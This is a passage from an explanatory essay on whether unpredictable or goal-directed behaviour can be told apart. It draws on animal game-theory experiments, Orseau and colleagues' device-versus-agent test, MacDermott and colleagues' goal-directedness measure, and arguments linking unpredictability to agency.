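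The first player now chooses tails more often, even though matching on heads is now worth more, because the second player has more to lose from heads and so avoids it, which makes heads less useful to the first. An observer who assumed the player was soft-optimal would wrongly infer from the 60% of tails that it valued tails more. The player's randomness isn't action noise, though the two look the same in a tally of its choices.

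The change barely affects log-loss. Entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.971, and an observer who keeps predicting 50% still loses exactly 1 bit per round. The change is also slow to detect, since an observer who starts at even odds between rates of 0.5 and 0.4 needs about 230 rounds on average to reach 99 to 1 in favour of 0.4.

The prediction of 40% also depends on the opponent. Against a machine that the player knows will choose heads half the time, the player should always choose heads, for average winnings of 0.5. So the observer has to know something about the player's beliefs. Even a correct response doesn't show that the player has a goal, since a machine following a fixed rule could respond the same way.

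Chimpanzees' choices in competitive games come close to what game theory predicts. *Chimpanzee choice rates in competitive games match equilibrium game theory predictions* (Martin, Bhui and colleagues, 2014) describes an experiment in which pairs of chimpanzees pressed left or right on touch screens. One animal earned food when the choices matched and the other when they didn't. Over three games the researchers changed the matcher's rewards but not the mismatcher's. If matching on the left pays three times as much as matching on the right, for example, the mismatcher should go right 75% of the time, so that the matcher gains nothing by favouring one side. The predicted rates for the mismatchers in the three games were 50%, 75% and 80%, and the observed rates were 50%, 73% and 79%.

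In the one game that people also played, people's choices were on average 13.5 percentage points from equilibrium, and the chimpanzees' were 2 points from it. But a player who chooses each option at the equilibrium rate can still be predictable from one choice to the next. A learning model based on the opponent's past choices fitted the chimpanzees' choices better than the people's, although that analysis left out the quarter of chimpanzee sessions with an extreme bias to one side.

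### Playing against a computer that looks for patterns

A computer opponent lets researchers control how much reward an animal loses by being predictable. *Prefrontal Contribution to Decision-Making under Free-Choice Conditions* describes how Barraclough and colleagues had two rhesus monkeys use eye movements to play a game like matching pennies against a computer. According to *Neural correlates of economic game playing*, monkeys in this kind of experiment tended to favour one side when the computer chose at random, which did not reduce their rewards. When the computer began to exploit such biases, they split their choices 50:50 but tended to repeat winning choices and abandon losing ones. When it exploited that habit too, their choices became less predictable.

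Harré (2018), in *Strategic Information Processing from Behavioural Data in Iterated Games*, measured such habits in bits. He reanalysed records of three monkeys that each played between 28,344 and 70,111 rounds against each of two programs. The first program looked for patterns only in the monkey's choices, while the second also used its rewards. Against the first program, the amount of information the previous round gave about the monkey's next choice rose over time. By the end it was nearly 1 bit for one monkey, which means that monkey's choices were almost completely predictable. Against the second program, it fell over time.

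A player with the repeat-a-win habit could be predictable and still go undetected by the first program. That program chooses at random as long as it finds no pattern, so wins and losses are as random as coin tosses. If a monkey always repeats its choice after a win and switches after a loss, its choices will then look random too. An observer who sees only the choices has 1 bit of uncertainty about each round, while one who also sees the rewards has none. Harré found no clear evidence that the monkeys followed this rule, and points out that in matching pennies it is indistinguishable from copying the computer's last move.

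In *Behavioral Variability through Stochastic Choice and Its Gating by Anterior Cingulate Cortex*, Tervo, Proskurin and colleagues (2014) put rats in front of two ports and rewarded them only when they chose the one that a computer hadn't predicted. Separate groups of 12, 13 and 12 rats faced three increasingly capable programs. Random choices would have won 50% of the time against any of them. The first group won 41.6% in its first session. Some of those rats later reached 60%, so they must have been outguessing the program. When the researchers replayed the first group's choices against the third program, the simulated win rate was only 30.6%. Rats that actually faced the third program made their choices more varied and eventually won about 48%.

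To test whether these rats were using a more elaborate strategy or had stopped using one, the researchers secretly changed the rules so that the sequence left, left, right always earned a reward. Random choice would win about 16% of the time and perfect repetition of the sequence 33%. Eight rats that had played the second program were winning 23.8% of the time by the third session. Sixteen that had played the third program were winning 14.5% of the time, no better than chance. These sixteen had produced the rewarded sequence about as often as the others in the first session, but they didn't learn from it.

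The researchers then silenced the anterior cingulate cortex, a brain region that seems to hold an animal's model of its surroundings. Rats facing the second program became harder to predict, so they won 47.6% of the time instead of 44.5%. Rats facing the third program were unaffected. In other animals trained against the third program, suppressing a noradrenaline input to the same region restored their ability to learn the hidden sequence, and they reached 22.2% by the third session.

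This is good evidence that rats can make themselves unpredictable when it benefits them. It also shows a weakness in testing for goals by changing the rewards. The rats that had faced the third program still had a use for food and had done well by ignoring past rewards, yet they did not respond to the new rewards for three sessions. A lack of response is therefore weak evidence that a system has no goal, especially soon after the change.

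Randomness under competitive pressure isn't always useful. In *Balancing model-based and memory-free action selection under competitive pressure*, people who became more random after losing did worse against both simulated and real opponents. But the paper also suggests that random choice may be a safe fallback against an opponent strong enough to predict the player.

### Erratic escapes

Many animals flee in varying directions when a predator attacks, and biologists have long supposed that this makes them harder to catch. Experiments in which people play the predator partly support this. *Behavioral anatomy of a hunt* describes a study by Jones and colleagues in which people steering a digital predator caught erratic targets less often than predictable ones. In a virtual-reality study by Richardson and colleagues, erratic movement reduced people's accuracy only when combined with predictable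 movement into a more complex path.

In *Responsive robotic prey reveal how predators adapt to predictability in escape tactics*, Szopa-Comley and Ioannou (2022) built robotic prey that fled when a fish came within 27 cm, and gave 27 blue acara cichlids 20 trials each. For some fish the prey always fled at the same angle, and for others the angle was random. Randomising the angle made no difference to how long the fish took to catch the prey. Fish that could anticipate the angle adjusted their approach speed to it. The others approached at an intermediate speed and, at least when the prey fled at a sharp angle, accelerated harder during the chase. They may have used more energy as a result, but unpredictability gave the prey no clear benefit.

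Varied escape directions may also have causes other than a strategy of randomness. Szopa-Comley and Ioannou mention limits on how prey can move or sense an attack. *Multiple preferred escape trajectories are explained by a geometric model* accounts for several favoured directions using the prey's turn and where the predator's attack ends. An observer who uses that model should lose fewer bits than one who treats the direction as random, even though the prey behaves the same for both.

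### Flies with nothing to look at

Unpredictable behaviour is harder to attribute to an animal's surroundings when they never change. Maye, Hsieh and colleagues (2007), in *Order in Spontaneous Behavior*, glued fruit flies to small hooks and measured how hard each fly tried to turn as it flew in place for 30 minutes. Thirteen flies flew inside a plain white drum, where turning had no effect on what they saw. Two more groups of 13 could control the movement of a striped or patterned surface. All the flies made sudden turns at irregular intervals.

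If noise triggered these turns at a constant average rate, the turns would form a Poisson process, but the flies produced too many long intervals for that. A process whose rate itself drifts at random can also produce long intervals, so the researchers shuffled the order of the intervals. Shuffling detectably changed the flies' records but not those of the simulated drifting process, so the order of the flies' turns carried information. The researchers then used part of each record to forecast the rest. Nonlinear models did better than linear ones. Forecasts of the intervals were weak, but forecasts of the raw turning force were much better.

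Maye and colleagues conclude that noise alone can't explain the flies' turns, and that the flies' brains contain an unstable nonlinear mechanism that generates variety. They argue that evolution favoured it because the pattern of turns resembles an efficient search for scattered food, and because varied movement helps a fly find out which of its sensations it controls. Their measurements are stronger evidence for the mechanism than for these benefits. The logistic map, for example, is also nonlinear and unstable but has no purpose. To show that the turns serve a search, researchers would have to vary where the food is and see whether the randomness of the flies' turns changes in a way that helps them find it.

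The same insect can look far more predictable when it has something to see. *Discriminating External and Internal Causes for Heading Changes in Freely Flying Drosophila* (Censi, Straw and colleagues, 2013) reports that a single feature of what a free-flying fly sees explains 93% of its turning decisions. An observer who recorded the turns but not the view would think much of the turning was spontaneous.

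### Choosing at random in order to learn

An agent may also have reason to randomise when nobody is trying to predict it. Suppose a mouse knows that the left arm holds food worth 0.6. The right arm is new, and there is a 25% chance that it always holds food worth 1 and a 75% chance that it is always empty. With one run left, the mouse should go left, because the right arm is worth only 0.25 on average. With ten runs left, always going left would bring a total of 6. Trying the right arm once, and then staying with the better arm, would bring

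0.25 × 10 + 0.75 × (9 × 0.6) = 6.55.

A mouse that can't do this calculation could choose its first arm by a coin toss and then stick with the better arm it knows. It would average 6.28, which is still better than never trying the right arm. If the food sometimes moves, an occasional random turn also helps the mouse notice the change.

An observer who assumes that the mouse already knows what both arms hold will misread an exploratory turn to the right as a slip or a preference. Varying the number of runs can help distinguish exploration from clumsiness. Exploration is more useful when the mouse has more runs left to use what it learns, whereas clumsiness should not make it slip more often on the first run than on the last. *Understanding psychiatric disorder by capturing ecologically relevant features of learning and decision-making* describes a task by Wilson and colleagues that separates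 random choice from deliberate exploration, and reports that people explored more when exploring was more useful. Magnetic stimulation over the right frontopolar cortex, at the front of the brain, affected people's deliberate exploration but not their random choices.

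## Testing whether a goal explains behaviour better than a rule

Seven left turns in ten runs favour cheese over water as the mouse's goal by 256 to 1. The same ten runs hardly show that the mouse has a goal at all. A mouse that chooses its arm by tossing a coin produces any given sequence of ten turns with probability 1/1,024, or 0.00098. A mouse that seeks cheese with 80% accuracy produces this one with probability 0.00168. The odds for the cheese-seeking mouse over the random one are therefore only

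(0.8⁷ × 0.2³) / 0.5¹⁰ = 1.7 to 1.

Each left turn multiplies the odds that the mouse is seeking cheese rather than turning at random by 0.8/0.5 = 1.6, and each right turn multiplies them by 0.2/0.5 = 0.4. If the mouse had gone left six times and right four times, the record would favour the random mouse by 2.3 to 1, yet it would still favour cheese over water by 16 to 1. An observer who compares only cheese with water can therefore become confident about the goal of a mouse that has none. If the mouse does seek cheese, the observer needs about 24 runs on average to reach odds of 99 to 1 over the random mouse, compared with 6 runs for cheese over water.

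The random mouse is also a weak alternative to compare with the cheese-seeker. The odds between the cheese-seeker and the clockwork mouse stay at 1 to 1 as long as the cheese stays on the left.

### Devices and agents on a grid

Orseau and colleagues compare goals with a very large set of rules at once. Their system is a triangle that moves up, down, left or right on a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The researchers choose the triangle's path, then calculate how probable that path would be if the triangle were a device following a rule, and how probable if it were an agent pursuing a goal.

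A device reacts only to its last move and to what is in the cell ahead, which can be a wall, an empty space or one of the four balloons. This gives 4 × 6 = 24 contexts and, with four possible moves in each, more than 10¹⁴ fixed rules. Devices can also be erratic, so each context has its own unknown probabilities for the four moves, and before seeing the path the observer treats every set of probabilities as equally likely. Averaging over these sets gives a probability of (k + 1)/(n + 4) for a move that the device has made k times in n previous encounters with the context. If a device meets the same context six times and makes the same move each time, the log-loss over those six moves is ln 84 = 4.4 nats, compared with 6 ln 4 = 8.3 for pure guessing.

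An agent wants to reach one of the four balloons. For each balloon, the observer works out the best moves from every square, and assumes that the agent departs from them at a constant rate ε. The observer doesn't know ε, so the method averages over every value from 0 to 1. Suppose there is always exactly one best move. A path of T moves, of which B are best moves, then has probability

(1/3)^(T − B) / ((T + 1) × C(T, B)),

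where C(T, B) is the number of ways to pick B moves out of T. The factor of 1/3 appears because there are three wrong moves to choose from. Not knowing ε costs surprisingly little. An agent that makes 20 best moves in a row has a loss of ln 21 = 3.0 nats, when guessing would lose 27.7. Not knowing which of the four balloons it wants adds at most ln 4 = 1.4.

The observer gives "device" and "agent" equal prior probabilities, so Bayes' rule gives

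P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / (P(path | agent) + P(path | device)).

The difference between the two log-losses is therefore the logarithm of the odds.

| Path | Device loss (nats) | Agent loss (nats) | Odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circling for 25 moves | 18.0 | 37.5 | over 250 million to 1 for device |
| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | about 940 to 1 for agent |
| A detour of 66 moves where 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | about 98,000 to 1 for agent |
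| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | about 12 to 1 for device |

For the circling triangle, the four goals predict the moves worse than random guessing, which would lose 25 ln 4 = 34.7 nats. The detour gives stronger evidence of agency than the direct path because a longer path provides more evidence, even though the triangle wasted nearly half its moves. The odds therefore measure the amount of evidence and are a poor guide to how well the system pursues its goal.

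The result also depends on which kinds of agent the observer considers. On one path, the triangle seems to head for one balloon, then turns and goes to another. An agent with a fixed goal has a loss of 92.1 nats, far above the device's 64.5. When Orseau and colleagues allow the agent to change its goal, with a probability that falls as the path goes on, its loss drops to 30.3, and the same path becomes strong evidence for an agent. On another path, the triangle turns whenever it meets a wall. Avoiding walls might seem to be its goal, but it isn't one of the four the observer considers, and the device has the lower loss, at 20.1 nats against the agent's 45.6. Orseau and colleagues argue that a goal adds nothing here because the rule "turn right at a wall" is so simple.

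### Why the random system counts as a device

The method gives the randomly moving triangle a probability of 0.92 of being a device, although the triangle follows no rule. This happens because the method allows only two answers, device or agent, and has to divide all the probability between them even when neither predicts the movement better than guessing. Pure guessing would have lost 100 ln 4 = 138.6 nats. The device description loses 3.0 nats more than that, and the agent description 5.5 more, because each includes random movement as a special case but also spreads its probability over many other possibilities.

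The 2.5-nat difference between the device's loss and the agent's is largely due to luck. On the four occasions when the triangle had just moved up and was facing a wall, it happened to go right every time. If it had gone a different way each time, the device's loss would have been 3.2 nats higher. With the agent's loss unchanged, the method would then have slightly favoured classifying the same random process as an agent.

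An observer can avoid this by adding pure guessing as a third hypothesis. With equal priors, guessing would get about 95% of the probability. "Device" would then mean that a rule predicts the behaviour, whereas in the original method it can also mean that nothing predicts it.

### One error rate or many

The method can't reach any conclusion at the mouse's junction, which has only two arms. If the mouse wants cheese, the formula gives a record of seven left turns and three right turns a probability of 1/(11 × 120) = 1/1,320. The probability is the same if the mouse wants water, because an average over every ε from 0 to 1 includes a water-seeker that goes the wrong way 80% of the time. It is also 1/1,320 for a device with a fixed but unknown chance of turning left, so the probability that the mouse is an agent stays at one half, however many runs are recorded.

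A goal explains behaviour better than a rule when it covers many situations with few estimated numbers. Moving the cheese therefore helps show whether the mouse is better described as an agent or a device. Suppose the cheese is on the left for 50 runs and on the right for 50, and the mouse goes toward it on 40 runs out of each 50. A device that can smell the cheese can still reproduce this behaviour, but describing the mouse that way requires estimating two turning rates, one for each position of the cheese. Describing it as an agent requires only a single error rate, which makes the record about 5 times as probable under the agent description. In a maze with 20 different junctions, the device description might need dozens of rates, while the agent description would still need one.

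How much better the agent description can do depends on the computation the observer takes for granted. Orseau and colleagues describe an idealised version of the test, in which the devices are all possible computer programs and each extra bit of program halves the prior probability. Any agent can then be written as a device that combines a planning program with the agent's goal. The agent description's advantage therefore can't exceed the length of the planning program, however long the observer watches. Orseau and colleagues suggest that the observer could also penalise slow programs, but the penalty would count the time devices spend planning and not the time agents do, so everything might look like an agent. They propose to compensate by lowering the prior probability of complicated goals.

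McGregor and colleagues raise a more basic difficulty by proving that every deterministic policy is the uniquely best one for some combination of goal and beliefs. For example, one can always say that a system, even a clockwork one, believes it will lose all chance of success if it departs from what it actually does. They call the result "a 'no-go theorem'" and present it as a challenge to tests like that of Orseau and colleagues, since systems that are optimal for something don't share a distinctive pattern of behaviour. The grid test avoids the problem by considering only four goals and assuming that the triangle knows the maze. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their own framework doesn't determine which goals and beliefs are better to attribute, so another principle is needed to exclude the contrived ones.

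### Measuring how much a goal helps

An observer can ask how much assuming a goal improves predictions of the mouse's behaviour, instead of asking whether the mouse is an agent. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea of Dennett's into a numerical measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness.

They start with a candidate reward function and need to know what behaviour it predicts. Predicting only perfect behaviour would exclude clumsy agents, so they consider every level of average reward that the system could achieve. For each level, they take the most random policy that achieves it, which avoids assuming anything about the system beyond its competence. At a single junction, these are the soft-optimal policies for the different values of β. In longer tasks they are the policies of an agent that gets a bonus for unpredictability, like the agents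 that Cao and colleagues study. The score uses whichever β predicts the system best:

score = max over β of the average of Σ [ln π_β(action | situation) − ln(1/number of actions)].

The sum is over the decisions in the task, and the average is over what the system does. The score is therefore the log-loss of pure guessing minus the log-loss of the best prediction based on the goal.

MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the measure with a mouse looking for cheese. The cheese is equally likely to be on either side, and the mouse goes toward it with probability 0.8. The best-fitting β is ln 2, which gives a loss of 0.50 nats. Guessing at random gives a loss of 0.69, so the mouse's score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would score 0.69, the highest possible with two options.

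For this mouse, the score and the residual unpredictability add up to ln 2, but they don't have to for other systems. When the cheese is on a random side, the clockwork mouse reaches it only half the time, so its score is zero, although its residual unpredictability is still 0.50 nats. We can therefore distinguish the two mice by their scores, but not by their unpredictability.

The score also measures the expected evidence per run. Over ten runs, a mouse scoring 0.193 should on average provide 1.93 nats in favour of seeking cheese over moving at random, which is odds of 6.9 to 1. Eight correct turns in ten give exactly those odds. The mouse that made seven fell slightly short of its expected number by chance.

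Scores range from zero, for a system that chooses uniformly at random, up to the sum of ln(number of options) over all the decisions. With ten decisions between two arms, the maximum is 6.9, so a score is hard to interpret without knowing the size of the task. Doubling all the rewards doesn't change the score, because halving β restores the same predictions. MacDermott and colleagues point out that if β were fixed, the score would depend on the scale of the rewards. With β = 1, the loss for an error-free mouse is 0.13 nats when the rewards are ±1 and 0.018 when they are ±2, so the mouse would look more goal-directed only because the observer chose larger numbers for the rewards.

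### Calculating the score

To find the best β, MacDermott and colleagues' algorithm starts from a guess and repeats three steps:

- It works out the soft-optimal policy for the current β.
- It compares the average reward that the real system gets with the average reward that this policy would get.
- It raises β if the real system does better and lowers β if it does worse.

The mouse averages 0.6 per run, while the model averages zero at β = 0. If each step increases β by the difference between the two averages, the next β is 0.6. The model then averages 0.54, and the following values of β are 0.663, 0.683 and 0.689, which approach ln 2 ≈ 0.693. The method can't get stuck at a wrong β, because the accuracy of the prediction has only one peak as β varies.

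If the reward function is unknown, the algorithm adjusts it too and takes the highest score over all candidates. When a neural network represents the reward, the search can miss the highest score, so the result is only a lower bound. Whether or not the reward function is known, the observer must be able to try different policies in the environment, because a recording of past behaviour isn't enough.

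A short recording also inflates the score. MacDermott and colleagues describe the average over recorded runs as an unbiased estimate, but that holds only if β is chosen in advance. If the observer picks the β that best fits ten runs, a mouse that tosses a coin will score about 0.05 on average. Its score will be positive unless it goes each way exactly five times, which has a 25% chance.

MacDermott and colleagues tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid. The agent starts in the top left and has to reach the top right, but the squares between them are a cliff, and a wind sometimes blows the agent an extra square upwards. The goal is worth +10, the cliff −10 and any other square −1. The first experiment used a series of policies, each of which made random moves more often than the last.

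| Rate of random moves | Score for the true reward | Score for the best reward the network found |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4 | 26.1 |
| 0.3 | 0.95 | 11.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 2.9 |
| 0.7 | 0.003 | 0.10 |

Both scores fall as behaviour becomes more random, as they should. But the network found rewards that predict the policies far better than the true reward does, probably because the policies slip just as often beside the cliff as elsewhere, while a soft-optimal agent with the true reward would be most careful there. With the true reward, the model can account for the slips beside the cliff only by lowering β, which makes its predictions worse everywhere else. The true reward may therefore score low because the model of mistakes is wrong, and the reward with the highest score need not be the real goal.

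The second experiment used policies that never erred but made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to four. The true reward scored 37.8 with one goal square, then 21.4, 16.8 and 18.9 as the goal grew. According to MacDermott and colleagues, the score fell overall because doing well is weaker evidence of trying when many policies do well. The score for the network's reward stayed between 32 and 35 because the agent always went to the nearest goal squares, and so behaved as if it wanted only those. With one goal square, the network's reward scored 34.3, below the true reward's 37.8, which shows that the search can miss the best answer.

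When researchers already know the goal, they can use simpler measures. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), for example, uses the share of optimal moves, the policy's entropy and its distance from the optimal policy.

### When an agent with a goal scores zero

A camera that sometimes records the wrong arm makes the mouse look less goal-directed. If it errs on one run in ten, the records show the mouse choosing the cheese arm 74% of the time, and the score falls from 0.19 to 0.12. At three runs in ten, the figure is 62% and the score is 0.03, which is below the average for a mouse choosing at random on a ten-run record. An observer who knows the camera's error rate can correct for it and recover the score of 0.19.

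A strategic opponent can reduce the score to zero even without recording errors. In matching pennies, a player facing an equilibrium opponent wins half the time whatever it does. Since every policy earns the same average reward, the prediction from the player's goal is the most random policy, which chooses heads and tails equally. This is no better than guessing, so the score is zero. If the payoffs change so that matching on heads wins 2, the score is still zero even when the player correctly shifts to 40% heads, because the opponent's new equilibrium strategy again makes every choice equally good.

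The observer could change the opponent instead. If a machine plays heads 60% of the time in the original game, a player who wants to match and has noticed the pattern will always choose heads and score the maximum of 0.69. So a low score in one environment is weak evidence that a system has no goal, particularly if the goal has nothing to influence there.

### Missing cheese and other objections

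In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) object to the measure using the example of a mouse that may be looking for cheese in a maze that has none. They argue that because no strategy can succeed, wandering is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese, and the definition would count any agent as directed toward anything it can't influence. MacDermott and colleagues had already proved that the score is zero whenever the system can't affect the reward. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge this in a footnote, but reply that zero is also the highest score available in that case, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed toward the cheese.

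A measure that scores everything zero doesn't seem too permissive, but the example does show that it can't recognise a search that is bound to fail. A mouse that follows a false smell of cheese down the left arm every day has a goal in any ordinary sense. To give it a positive score, the observer would have to calculate the best moves in the maze the mouse believes it is in, which requires knowing the mouse's beliefs as well.

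Rajcic and Søgaard's point about granularity is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or something yellow, and it may want to eat now or to store food for later. If every piece of cheese in the maze has been yellow, "cheese" and "yellow things" get the same score. An experimenter can separate these two with a block of yellow wax, but there are always finer distinctions, and the experimenter can use the measure to compare only the goals that somebody has thought to distinguish.

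They also consider two mice heading for the same cheese. Each mouse's best choice depends on what the other will do, and calculating this for both quickly becomes infeasible as the number of decisions grows. An observer who already knows the second mouse's policy can treat it as part of the environment, as with the opponent in the matching pennies calculation. But this leaves out any attempt by the mice to influence or mislead each other.

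MacDermott and colleagues note that their measure gives any deterministic policy the maximum score if the candidate rewards can depend directly on its actions. They therefore consider it uninformative to measure how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it writes. The two mice show the same effect. The clockwork mouse scores 0.19 if the reward depends on which way it turns. If the reward depends on getting the cheese, and the cheese moves at random, the clockwork mouse scores zero and the real one 0.19. Leaving out a variable that the system's goal depends on makes the score misleadingly low.

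The measure can't always separate means from ends. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a distant outcome only through a nearer one, and the nearer outcome determines the probability of the distant one, the system scores at least as high for the nearer outcome. A mouse that enters a passage to reach the food at its end will score at least as high for entering the passage as for reaching the food. But this also lets an observer find signs of a long-term goal before the long-term outcome occurs.

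A mouse that avoids cheese 80% of the time also scores 0.19 for wanting it. β can be negative, so the measure treats getting as little cheese as possible the same as getting as much as possible. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that the score measures how unlikely it is that the mouse succeeds or fails by accident. They also suggest a simple correction, making the score negative for any system that does worse than random choice, which would give the cheese-avoider −0.19.

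Finally, the score describes behaviour only in the situations the system has met. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves differ and they therefore spend their time in different parts of the maze. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that interventions might help, because a real goal should keep predicting behaviour after conditions change, whereas a goal that happened to fit shouldn't.

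### Agency relative to a frame

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, because a measurement shows only how well a formal model fits a system. Abel, Barreto and colleagues reach a similar conclusion with a different argument in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025). They use a common definition, on which a system is an agent if it has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its actions to that goal. They argue that an observer must make a choice before checking each condition, and that the system itself doesn't determine that choice. They call the four choices together a reference frame.

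The observer must first decide what belongs to the system. Biehl (2018), in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents*, argues that we must identify an entity before we can attribute a series of actions to it and look for a goal in them. Abel and colleagues cite Niels Bohr's example of a person holding a stick, where the stick can count as part of the person or of the surroundings. Similarly, the boundary of an artificial agent could include or exclude the random number generator.

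The choice of boundary between agent and environment can change the score a lot. Suppose the mouse's brain always sends the signal to turn toward the cheese, but its legs turn the opposite way 20% of the time. If the observer counts the legs as part of the agent, the agent goes toward the cheese 80% of the time and scores 0.19. If the observer counts only the brain as the agent, the legs' errors become part of the environment, and the brain makes the best available choice on every run and scores 0.69.

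Whether a system is the source of its actions also depends on which causes the observer includes in the model. One could say that a thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the room to 20 degrees, so the observer needs some principle for rejecting empty goals. The observer must also choose what counts as adaptive. A policy that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive in one sense but not in another, because it always responds to the same input in the same way.

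Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and leave a proof and a formal definition of frames to later work. They show that observers have to make these choices, but not that all choices are equally good. They mention predictive usefulness as one way to select a frame, and some frames do badly by that standard. For example, an observer who treats the left and right halves of the mouse as separate agents will find it hard to predict either half without the other.

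The score depends on the choice of boundary, actions and candidate goals, just as speed depends on a frame of reference, but both can still be measured. Two observers who make the same choices must agree that the mouse scores 0.19. They can also compare systems, and if the cheese moves at random and the reward depends on who gets it, both will find that the real mouse scores higher than the clockwork one.

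Observers can also test how far a conclusion depends on their assumptions. Within the set of rules and goals that Orseau and colleagues consider, an observer would doubt that the circling triangle is a device only if they had thought agents more than 250 million times as likely as devices beforehand. For the random triangle, prior odds of 12 to 1 in favour of an agent would be enough. Changing the set of goals can matter more than changing the prior, as it did for the triangle that switched balloons, so a careful observer would vary both.

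Observers who describe an agent differently can still test their predictions about what it will do in a new situation. One may say that a mouse wants cheese, and another that it is a device with a rule for following smells. If they expect the mouse to turn different ways after someone moves the cheese, at least one of them is wrong.

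## Arguments that unpredictability marks agency

An observer can't tell whether a system has a goal from how unpredictable its behaviour is, since a fair coin and a player of matching pennies can both produce one bit of entropy per flip or move. Several people have still argued that unpredictability is related to agency, the capacity to act and make choices. They disagree about whether the relevant unpredictability is in the system itself or only reflects the observer's ignorance of it.

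### Agency as a failure to predict

The simplest argument is that agency is something observers attribute to systems they can't explain. A program that keeps malfunctioning can seem hostile to its user, while the programmer who wrote it sees only a bug. Someone who gets good at a fighting game may find that their friends react to each attack the same way every time, and playing them starts to feel like playing a machine. A much better player may feel the same about playing that person. By extension, a being that could predict people perfectly would have no reason to think of them as agents.

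The argument doesn't imply that every random thing is an agent, because an observer can understand something without being able to predict it. An observer who knows that a coin is fair loses exactly as much as expected. The argument applies to observers whose predictions fail in ways they didn't expect, or who have no useful predictions. The overconfident observer, who puts the chance of a left turn at 95% when it is really 80%, expects to lose 0.29 bits per run but loses 0.92. Once this observer learns the true figure, the mouse should seem less like an agent, even though its next turn is still uncertain.

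One objection is that predictable things can have goals. A programmer can write a simulated robot that hunts for food, know exactly what it will do next, and still naturally describe it as looking for food. The players in the fighting game may have seemed mechanical because they were predictably bad. If an expert could foresee a player's moves because each was the best available, the expert would probably admire the player's judgement.

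Unpredictable things can also seem to have no goals, as the weather does to most people today. A defender of the argument could reply that we understand the weather in the way we understand a coin toss, because forecasters give fairly reliable probabilities, which are good enough for everyday planning. Someone fleeing a tornado that turned toward them whichever way they ran would soon feel that it was after them.

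But the tornado seems purposeful because its movements depend on the person's in a way that brings it closer. If it wandered unpredictably regardless of where the person went, it would be just as hard to escape by planning ahead, but it would seem much less like a pursuer. Even a tornado that did follow someone might not be chasing them. Running might disturb the air and draw the tornado along, as a magnet draws iron filings. A failed prediction is a reason to look for a better explanation, but that explanation need not involve a goal.

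### Why people see minds in unpredictable things

The argument works better as a description of how people think. Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues (2010), in *Making Sense by Making Sentient*, first surveyed students about their computers. Among 49 students, those who had more trouble with their computers were more likely to say that the computer seemed to have a mind of its own (r = 0.52). Among another 63, those who had more trouble were more likely to think that the computer behaved as if it had beliefs and desires (r = 0.34). These correlations don't establish causation. People who know little about computers, for example, might both have more trouble with them and be readier to describe them in this way.

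The researchers then ran an experiment in which 32 people rated 30 gadgets. One was Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. Some people read that they could program it either to run away or to jump on them when they pressed the snooze button. Others read that it would do one or the other. Each person read predictable descriptions of half the gadgets and unpredictable descriptions of the rest. They rated, from 1 to 7, how much each gadget had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions. The average rating was 2.02 for unpredictable gadgets and 1.69 for predictable ones. People also thought the unpredictable gadgets were less attractive and less efficient, so they weren't simply rating those gadgets higher on everything.

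The difference is too consistent to be luck, but it is small, and both averages are near the bottom of the scale. The descriptions also changed how much control people expected to have, which fell from 5.11 to 2.85 on a similar scale, so the effect may come partly from a lack of control. It probably doesn't come from unpredictability reminding people of humans. When the researchers asked 39 other people which kind of movement was more typical of a human, 24 chose predictable movement.

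Waytz and colleagues think people see minds in things because they want to understand and control their surroundings. People know a lot about minds, so treating a gadget as if it had one helps them make sense of it. In later experiments, people did this more when they had an incentive to predict a thing's behaviour accurately, and thinking of something as humanlike made it seem more predictable. This helps explain why a faulty computer can seem to have a mind, but it isn't evidence that the computer has one.

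People also attribute goals to movements they can predict. In *Reasoning about ‘irrational’ actions*, Schachner and Carey (2013) showed 128 adults an animated character that jumped, slid to one side and back, jumped again and slid to the other side. For 26 adults, the scene included coloured balls and boxes, and the character's movements put each ball in the box of the same colour. All 26 said the character was sorting the balls. The other 102 saw the same movements in an empty space. Of these, 50 said the character's aim was the movements themselves, 33 suggested another aim, such as reaching for something out of sight, and only two said it had no intention.

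Of the 43 people who thought the movements were the goal, 36 expected Tim to continue the pattern, compared with only 15 of the 26 who watched the same video but suggested some outside aim. The first group therefore saw a goal in behaviour that they found quite predictable.

The explanation "He wants to move like that" would fit anything Tim did, just as some reward functions fit a policy only because they copy it. People seemed to give this explanation when they couldn't find a better one. In another experiment, Tim held a star and jumped toward a box with a star on it. None of 30 people said jumping was his goal when he went straight toward the box, but 10 of 30 did when he then jumped back.

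People also had to believe that Tim was moving deliberately. When a machine pushed him along the original path while he slept, none of 30 people said that he intended the movements, compared with 14 of 30 who saw him move by himself. Tim had eyes and a human name, which encouraged people to see him as an agent from the start, so the experiments are better evidence about which goals people attribute than about when they first decide that something has goals.

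### Questions that no program can answer

Some theorists want a kind of unpredictability that doesn't depend on the observer. Azadi (2025), in *Computational Irreducibility as the Foundation of Agency*, looks for it in the theory of computation. A type of yes-or-no question is undecidable if no program can answer it correctly in every case. The standard example is the halting problem, which asks whether a given program will ever finish running. Azadi argues that some questions about the future behaviour of any truly autonomous system are undecidable, and that this distinguishes autonomous systems from all others.

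Azadi calls a system autonomous if it meets three conditions:

- It has internal states that don't depend only on its current input.
- Its own internal logic helps to determine what it does.
- It can read from its environment and write to it.

The proof constructs an agent that meets these conditions and imitates a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. The agent's internal states correspond to the machine's states, and the environment serves as the machine's memory. Determining whether this agent will ever stop is equivalent to determining whether a program will ever halt, so no method can do it for every starting point.

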